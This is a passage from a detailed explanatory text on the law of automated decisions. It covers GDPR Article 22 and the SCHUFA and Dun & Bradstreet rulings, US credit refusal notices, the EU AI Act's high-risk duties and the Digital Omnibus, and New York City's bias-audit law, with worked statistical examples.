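Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract.
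- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. An automated decision may rely on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data, so a score that uses them does not break this rule, though it may break discrimination law.

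Article 15 lets people see the data a company holds about them. They can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" if the company makes automated decisions covered by Article 22. A company that can say it made no such decision may therefore avoid the duty to explain.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called *SCHUFA*, arose after a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency for her data and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

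The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. On appeal, a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. The answer depended on three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The court read the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculated the score, so this was not in dispute.
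3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases if the score was too low.

The Court of Justice concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly".

A narrower reading of Article 22 would have left OQ without an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain how it had calculated the score, and the bank, which might have had that duty, generally would not have known. Companies could also have avoided Article 22 by having one calculate the score and another make the decision.

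This reasoning would probably cover the SafeRent Score if, as Mary Louis's landlord told her, landlords could not override it. It also differs from the Second Circuit's reasoning in the CoreLogic case, where the court treated the landlord's choices as a reason to excuse the screening company.

The court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. It clearly applies if a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but it may not if the bank refuses 60 of them after looking at their income and savings. The credit agency's duties therefore depend on how lenders use its scores, which the agency may not know.

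The Court of Justice also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it binds companies even if nobody complains. SCHUFA therefore needed an exception. A German statute regulates scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was enough, because it covers the use of scores and not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court, but said that any national law authorising automated decisions must require companies to minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects.

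An agency might instead try to rely on the exception for contracts between the person and "a data controller", meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which could include the bank. Even if the exception applied, the right to human intervention would be of limited use against the agency, because its staff can correct a score but cannot grant a loan.

### Employees who only sign off

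Bank employees sometimes took part in the decisions but followed SCHUFA's scores in almost every case, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The Court of Justice treated the score itself as the decision, so it did not have to say whether those employees exercised real judgment. That question remains open when an organisation calculates its own score and an employee approves the result.

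European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and removed from its platform. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

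How often reviewers disagree with the software is, alone, weak evidence of how carefully they check it. An employee who accepts 998 of 1,000 recommendations may be approving them unread or carefully checking a very good model. A company could find out by including some files with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many the reviewers catch. The EU's AI Act instead gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions even if a human made them.

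### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

In the later case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone operator had refused to give a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain sociodemographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent even suggested that her credit was very good.

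An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was inadequate, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done enough. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended giving her:

- the personal data used, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different answers received the same value.

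The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's explanation.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and show her which data the company used and how. The company must explain even a complicated calculation, but neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be acceptable to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company had used one method to assess CK and described another to her, it also had to explain why the results differed.

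This standard suits someone deciding whether to contest a refusal, but it does not let her verify the explanation. A company could send a clear but false explanation, which an expert might expose if given the formula and other people's scores. The court addressed this problem by requiring a company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data to give them to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

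That is better protection than Eric Loomis received in Wisconsin, where the judges themselves did not know how COMPAS worked. It is also slow to enforce. CK won her first ruling in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the Court of Justice decided her case more than five years later. Regulators can sometimes act faster. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a finance company €492,000 for failing to properly explain automated credit card refusals.

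### Two refusal letters

The following letter from an invented lender would probably meet the court's standard:

> We refused your loan because your credit score was 580 and we require at least 600. Software calculated the score from your income, debts, payment record and time at your current address. Your two late payments in March and April lowered it by 35 points, and your card debt of €6,200 lowered it by 15. Without the late payments, your score would have been 615 and we would have approved the loan. You can reply to this letter to correct any errors or to ask for an employee to review the decision.

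This one would probably fail:

> We refused your loan because our assessment found insufficient creditworthiness. We calculate risk as 1/(1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₂₄x₂₄)), giving appropriate weight to sociodemographic factors. Further details are trade secrets.

The second letter contains a real formula but does not identify the 24 inputs or connect any of them to the refusal. The lender also decides for itself that the rest is secret.

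Even a truthful explanation can be selective. Suppose the lender's model also used postcode, and the applicant would have gained 30 points by living in another district. A letter that mentioned only the late payments would be accurate, but it would omit an input that might be a proxy for ethnic origin. The applicant is better protected if the lender has to list all the data it used.

### American refusal notices

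Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, American lenders that refuse credit must either give the applicant their reasons or send a notice of the right to ask for them. Lenders generally have 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of their decision. The reasons must be specific, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

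If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau and disclose any credit score it used, with the main factors that lowered the score. The lender must also tell the applicant that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. SCHUFA made much the same argument in Europe and lost. American applicants still get reasons because the lender must find them out and disclose them, even if another company built the model.

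The reasons can be very brief. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time. The lender does not have to tell her how close she came to approval or what would have changed the result. Federal credit law also gives her no general right to human review. Colorado's new law will offer such review in some cases from January 2027.

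The commentary also allows different ways of choosing the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different answers:

| | Income | Payment record | Time at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Average for people who barely passed | 45 | 50 | 15 |
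| Average for all applicants | 65 | 48 | 16 |

The applicant falls furthest short on payment record (by 20 points) when compared with people who barely passed, and on income (by 25 points) when compared with all applicants. Both reasons are accurate, but they would lead her to take different steps before applying again.

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders may not use a complex model if they cannot properly explain its refusals. In a second circular, in 2023, it added that ticking the closest reason on the bureau's sample form is not enough if that is not the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and has said it will issue guidance sparingly, so the circulars are a poor guide to what it will now enforce. But the duty to give specific reasons remains in force, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted.

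### Why one explanation rarely reveals discrimination

An explanation can expose direct discrimination if it lists a protected characteristic among the inputs. Such an explanation could have shown Dutch parents that the tax authority's risk model scored nationality. Explanations can also reveal a suspicious proxy or a factual mistake.

Indirect discrimination is harder to detect because it concerns rates across groups. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has lived at their address for less than two years and approves everyone else. In each of two towns, 1,000 native-born and 1,000 foreign-born people apply:

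| | Native-born refused | Foreign-born refused | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 100 | 400 | 60% ÷ 90% = 0.67 |
| Town B | 100 | 120 | 88% ÷ 90% = 0.98 |

Every refused applicant in both towns would receive the same accurate explanation, although the rule has a large unequal effect in only one town.

Collecting many letters would be of limited help. A campaign group that gathered all 500 refusals in Town A would find that 80 percent had gone to foreign-born people. It would find the same share if 1,000 native-born and 4,000 foreign-born people had applied and the lender had refused a tenth of each group. To tell these situations apart, the group would also need to know whom the lender had approved.

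Comparing two people can also mislead. In 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, but it criticised how the card's issuer explained its decisions.

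A European data protection authority could do a similar analysis, since the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs from a company. The year of scores that the Vienna expert requested would also help if someone added each person's sex or ethnic origin. An applicant can use her explanation to persuade a regulator to investigate, but Article 15 gives her no right to the results by group.

### Changes in the EU and the United Kingdom

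In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new wording would set out when organisations may make solely automated decisions instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. But the proposal keeps the same three exceptions, so a second change may matter more. It widens the contract exception, which a company could rely on even if a person could have made the decision. A bank with enough loan officers to assess every application could then replace them with software more easily, though it would still have to offer human intervention afterwards.

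National governments have resisted at least part of this. Their first compromise draft in the Council, where they negotiate EU laws, appeared to drop the proposed change to Article 22's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The preamble to a revised draft in May stated that people have a right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own, and no date was set for that vote. The existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

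The United Kingdom has already loosened its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may make significant decisions automatically on most of the legal grounds for using personal data. They no longer need to rely on one of the three exceptions unless the decision uses sensitive data. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. British courts do not have to follow *SCHUFA*, which was decided after Brexit, so a British credit agency can still argue that only the lender makes the decision.

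## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk decision systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates decision software before anyone uses it and requires developers to check for bias against whole groups. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a person can usually get an explanation only after a company has scored or refused her, and the explanation covers only her own case. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act duties that matter most for discrimination, which will now begin in December 2027 for hiring software.

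### Why a hiring tool is high-risk

If the developer of the warehouse company's scoring software sells it to employers in the EU, the Act applies to the developer as a "provider", even if the developer is American. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high-risk AI*, the Act may also directly bind a US company that uses a recruitment tool to assess candidates in the EU.

The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. This definition includes a model fitted to past employees' records but probably not a set of fixed rules written by staff, so Michigan's fraud detection system, MiDAS, might have fallen outside the Act.

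The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, most of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes systems for education, employment, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the wording on recruitment, which covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Annex III does not mention rental housing, so a tenant screening score would be high-risk only if it counted as a credit score.

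A listed system can escape the high-risk category if it does only a minor task, such as a narrow procedural one. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them automatically. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on where the line falls, which are not binding. Its AI Act Service Desk gives these examples:

| Tool | Classification |
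|---|---|
| Ranks applicants or labels them "high fit" or "low fit" | High-risk, even if recruiters can override it |
| Chooses which social media users see a job advertisement | High-risk |
| Organises the information in CVs into a searchable database | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
| Looks for bias in past hiring decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt |
| Helps an applicant tailor her own CV | Not a recruitment system |

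The first example closely resembles Workday's Candidate Skills Match. Such a feature would be high-risk even if, as Workday argues, employers make the final decision. The exemption for CV databases is harder to justify, because software that fails to recognise a qualification could hide an applicant from every recruiter who searches for that qualification.

### What the developer must do

Before selling a hiring tool, the developer must assess its risks and set up a quality management system. The training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The developer must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures to prevent and reduce them.

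In the warehouse example, the developer would have to notice that 50 women were too few to show whether gaps in work history predict quitting among women as they do among men. It might then collect more women's records or remove work-history gaps as a factor in the model.

The developer must also write technical documentation that includes test reports and the metrics used to measure possible discriminatory effects. It must keep these documents for ten years and show them to regulators on request. In the American case, Workday withheld its bias tests because its lawyers had organised them. An EU developer must document its testing to comply with the Act, but the public and rejected applicants have no right to see the documents.

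The developer must design the tool so that people can oversee it while it is in use. A recruiter must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override it. But the experiment by Wilson, Caliskan and their colleagues suggests that recruiters might not override a score even when they can.

The developer assesses the tool's compliance itself, without needing outside approval, and registers the tool in an EU database. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones may need an independent assessment. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two.

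### What the employer must do

The warehouse company must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to intervene. It must also monitor how the tool works, tell applicants that it uses the tool in decisions about them, and keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is short for a discrimination case, since Derek Mobley sued in 2023 over applications going back to 2017.

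Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the employer for an explanation if the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act applies even if a recruiter made a real decision with an AI tool's help. It gives a rejected applicant a right to an explanation only where EU law does not already provide one, so she would still use the GDPR to ask about a fully automated rejection.

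The warehouse company might tell her that it interviews people who score above 0.60, that the tool scored her 0.52, and that a two-year gap in her work history lowered her score most. If the gap was for childcare, she would have reason to suspect sex discrimination, but she would not learn how many other women the tool had rejected. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To challenge indirect discrimination, people would need figures by group, which Article 86 does not mention.

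### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. It also applies to any company that uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A city that used the warehouse's tool to hire street cleaners would have to do an assessment, but the warehouse company would not. Systems for managing critical infrastructure are exempt regardless of who uses them.

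The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The deployer may reuse parts of the data protection assessment that the GDPR often requires.

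Such an assessment could have made the Dutch tax authority explain why its risk model scored nationality. But a deployer can complete one without measuring anything. Amsterdam carried out a human rights assessment of Smart Check, yet discovered only in the pilot that the corrected model wrongly flagged women more often than men. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and that national authorities may require more, whereas the Act fully harmonises the duties of developers.

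### Using racial data to find racial bias

To test for racial bias, a developer needs to know or estimate people's race. The GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing sensitive data, which include racial and ethnic origin. Sex and age are not sensitive data under the GDPR, so testing for sex or age bias is easier.

Estimating ethnic origin from surnames and addresses, as American lenders do, does not avoid the prohibition on processing sensitive data, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait are also sensitive. People can give explicit consent, but a job applicant may not feel free to refuse, and those who consent may differ from those who don't.

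The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this exception to deployers and to other AI systems, and replacing strict necessity with a looser necessity test. Lawmakers accepted the extension but kept strict necessity, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

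The resulting provision, Article 4a, is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It has applied since July 27, 2026, well before the duty to test for bias, so that developers can prepare. An organisation may use sensitive data only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
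- It limits re-use of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

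Article 4a permits employers to test for bias but does not oblige them to. Nor does it make applicants state their ethnic origin.

The ban on sharing could cause trouble because one employer may have too little data. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the warehouse, 100 of them from an ethnic minority, and half of each group agree to state their origin. The tool passes 180 of the 450 majority applicants who answer and 14 of the 50 minority applicants. The impact ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. The overall pass rate is 0.388, so the standard error of the difference is

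√(0.388 × 0.612 × (1/450 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.073

and z is 0.12 ÷ 0.073, or about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. With the same results from a second employer of the same size, z would rise to about 2.3.

The developer could combine the two sets of records, but Article 4a bars other parties from receiving them. An employer might argue that the developer is not another party because it is only the employer's data processor, acting on its instructions. The text does not settle this, and an outside auditor would face the same question. Each employer could more safely run the test itself and send the developer only the totals, which do not identify anyone if the groups are large enough.

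A corrected model can turn out to be biased on new applicants, as Amsterdam's did. A developer that deletes its data after one correction will therefore need new data to check whether the correction still works, though it can keep the aggregate results.

Article 4a also covers correcting bias, so a developer could use ethnic origin to reweight training data, as Amsterdam did with nationality. It does not authorise a lower cutoff for one ethnic group, which would still be direct discrimination unless it qualified as lawful positive action. The Court of Justice has interpreted positive action narrowly in cases about hiring.

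A separate Commission proposal would amend the GDPR. It includes an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets unintentionally, but this would do little for bias testing, because testers have to seek out such data deliberately. The proposal was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), and the European Parliament has yet to adopt a position.

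### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them, but kept the Act's original 2030 deadline for older systems intended for public authorities:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems, including those for hiring, credit and benefits | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
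| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The European Union justified the delay by citing late technical standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, which member states should have designated by August 2025.

The standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. A developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*). A standard could, for example, specify which groups to compare and how to measure differences between them. But the presumption would not protect an employer from a claim under equality law.

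Many older systems may never have to comply. If a private company's system was on the market before December 2, 2027, the Act applies to its developer and users only after a significant change in its design. The exemption covers the product model, so the developer could keep selling an unchanged hiring tool to new customers for years. This gives developers a reason to launch early and to leave flawed tools unfixed. It is unclear whether routine retraining on new data would count as a significant design change.

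The exemption also undermines Article 86. The Omnibus did not postpone that article, which formally began to apply on August 2, 2026. But an employer asked for an explanation today can reply that the Act does not yet apply to its tool, because the tool was on the market before the high-risk duties began. That seems the better reading of the text, so most applicants will probably have to wait until at least December 2027.

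### What the Act leaves to equality law

The Act sets no threshold for unacceptable bias. Suppose the warehouse tool's developer finds an impact ratio of 0.70, tries several alternatives and documents why it kept the original model. A regulator could ask whether the developer's measures were "appropriate", but the Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule and no express duty to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. In this respect the Act resembles Colorado's repealed duty of reasonable care, though it specifies in more detail what developers must do.

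The developer also has some choice over which groups to compare. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 native-born women, 40 of 100 native-born men, 60 of 100 foreign-born men and 40 of 100 foreign-born women. Women and men pass at the same overall rate, as do native-born and foreign-born applicants, but foreign-born women pass much less often than native-born women. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines whether Article 27 protects people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. Equality law may not help the foreign-born women either, because the Court of Justice held in *Parris* (2016) that there is no separate category of combined discrimination if neither ground alone establishes discrimination.

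A rejected applicant cannot claim damages under the AI Act. She can complain to the market surveillance authority, but any fine goes to the state. In 2022 the Commission proposed a liability directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but in February 2025 it announced plans to withdraw the proposal. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, cover injury and damage to property but not discrimination by itself.

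She would therefore sue under national equality law, and the developer's documentation could supply the facts she needs to shift the burden of proof to the employer. An impact ratio of 0.70 on a large sample would be good evidence of a particular disadvantage, and the record of rejected alternatives could show that the employer had a less harmful option. The employer may cite its compliance with the Act, but this should carry little weight because the Act does not determine whether the disparity was justified.

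### How equality bodies can get the evidence

The applicant cannot demand the documentation herself, but Article 77 gives access to public authorities that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. These authorities could originally ask companies directly, but under the Omnibus they apply to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents without undue delay. They keep any power that other laws give them to question companies themselves.

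If the documents do not show whether discrimination occurred, the rights authority can ask the regulator to organise a technical test of the system. For the warehouse tool, the regulator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in a gap for childcare to see how the tool treats the gap. The employer's records would show how many women that treatment affects.

Two directives adopted in 2024 strengthen the national equality bodies that assist victims of discrimination. Member states had until June 19, 2026 to give these bodies independence, adequate resources and the power to investigate suspected discrimination. Equality bodies must also be able to submit observations to a court and do at least one of the following: sue in their own name, sue on behalf of victims, or join a case in support of victims.

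An equality body's power to sue in its own name is particularly useful in cases involving software, because victims may not know that a tool rejected them. In *Feryn* (2008), a case brought by Belgium's equality body, the Court of Justice found that an employer could discriminate directly even without an identifiable victim. But the directives don't require governments to give equality bodies this power.

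Together, Article 77 and the directives could solve much of the problem that left Mobley's lawyers arguing over access to data. They depend on regulators having the staff to run technical tests and on developers having written the documents. Older systems are exempt from the duty to create these documents, so they may have none. Confidentiality rules also limit what an equality body may share with the applicant it is helping.

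### Industry's objections

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. The Omnibus gave developers of hiring tools 16 more months. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor, considers that inadequate. She argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus's changes are mostly cosmetic.

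One complaint about the high-risk rules is their cost. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the Commission estimates this cost at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Spread over 100,000 applications, the higher figure comes to about 40 cents each, but a start-up with five small customers would have to recover about €8,000 from each of them. The Omnibus eases this burden somewhat by letting independent small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, simplify parts of their quality management systems, which only the very smallest companies could do before.

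Careful employers would need some of this work even without the Act. European law can already require them to prove that a hiring tool does not discriminate, which is hard to do without the developer's test results. The objection is stronger for systems that fall into a high-risk category but pose little danger, though the exemptions for tasks such as scheduling interviews partly address it.

The complaint about missing standards was fair in 2026, because a developer could not know which tests regulators would accept. That justifies postponing the duties until the standards are ready, but not exempting older systems indefinitely. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the rules long after its developer knows how to comply.

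## New York City's bias audits and proposals for enforcement

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It requires employers to publish the results. The EU's AI Act will require developers to test hiring tools for bias, but the public will not see the results.

### What the audit measures

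New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The law covers software that produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation by a method such as machine learning, in which the computer determines at least some of the inputs or weights. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

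The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a category that scores above the median for all applicants.

The city's rule gives the example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33. An employer could keep using this tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio.

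The employer must post on its website the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each category. It must also state where the data came from and how many people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. The employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

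The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, so it would not have helped Derek Mobley with his age claim.

### How a published ratio can mislead

An employer may post an audit that uses several employers' data, as long as it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose three employers use the same tool, and employer A sets a stricter cutoff than the others:

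| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Employer C | 160 of 400 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 0.95 |

Employer A selects Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants, but it can post the pooled ratio of 0.95. Pooling helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for a meaningful test, but the city could require each employer to publish its own figures beside the pooled ones. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 audits published by early November 2024 in *Auditing the Audits*, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

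The scoring rate can also miss a disparity, because few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the ratio of scoring rates is 1. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, made up of 140 men and 60 women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.06 ÷ 0.14, or 0.43.

Missing data cause further trouble. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these people could change the results. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between

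*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

If a tool selected 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black and half of the white applicants, the published ratio of the two selection rates would be 0.90. If another 50 applicants whose race is unknown were all Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected. In the researchers' worst case, 70 percent of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. That case is unlikely because it assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. When the researchers assumed instead that these people had the same demographic mix as the other applicants, the figure was 28 percent.

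Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the rule allows when there is too little real data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group on average, so a large enough audit of this kind would make any tool look fair.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

Most employers have posted neither a bias audit nor a notice. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

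These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because the city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use the same software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each gives the score. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that employers can stay outside the law by making sure human managers play the predominant role. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

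An employer that posts nothing might not use a covered tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". The 18 audits would mean 90 percent compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 9 percent if 200 did. The study also missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants, and most employers in its sample hire Cornell graduates.

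The published audits may be unrepresentative too. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. That choice may have been rational, since a low ratio could help a plaintiff in a much more expensive lawsuit.

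Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier finding less than it appears to, because each audit contains many ratios. If every audit has 20 ratios, and each ratio independently has a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 38 percent of audits will have at least one ratio below 0.8.

The city could require every employer above a certain size to state whether and how it uses software to score or rank applicants. A missing statement would then show a violation, and an employer that falsely denied using a tool would be breaking the law. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers file their audits with the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place. Some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

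### The city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75 percent of the comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem when it checked 32 companies' audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

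Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts bias audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took the 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers with published audits. They also report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is not very reassuring, because the check could not have found an employer that had posted nothing. The department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to study why so few people complain.

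Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine can issue subpoenas, which could show whether an employer that has posted nothing uses a covered tool. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), passed by the City Council, also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

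### Requiring or rewarding a search for bias

Local Law 144 requires employers to measure disparities but not to reduce them. Black and colleagues proposed a stronger duty for lenders, who would have to search for less discriminatory alternatives.

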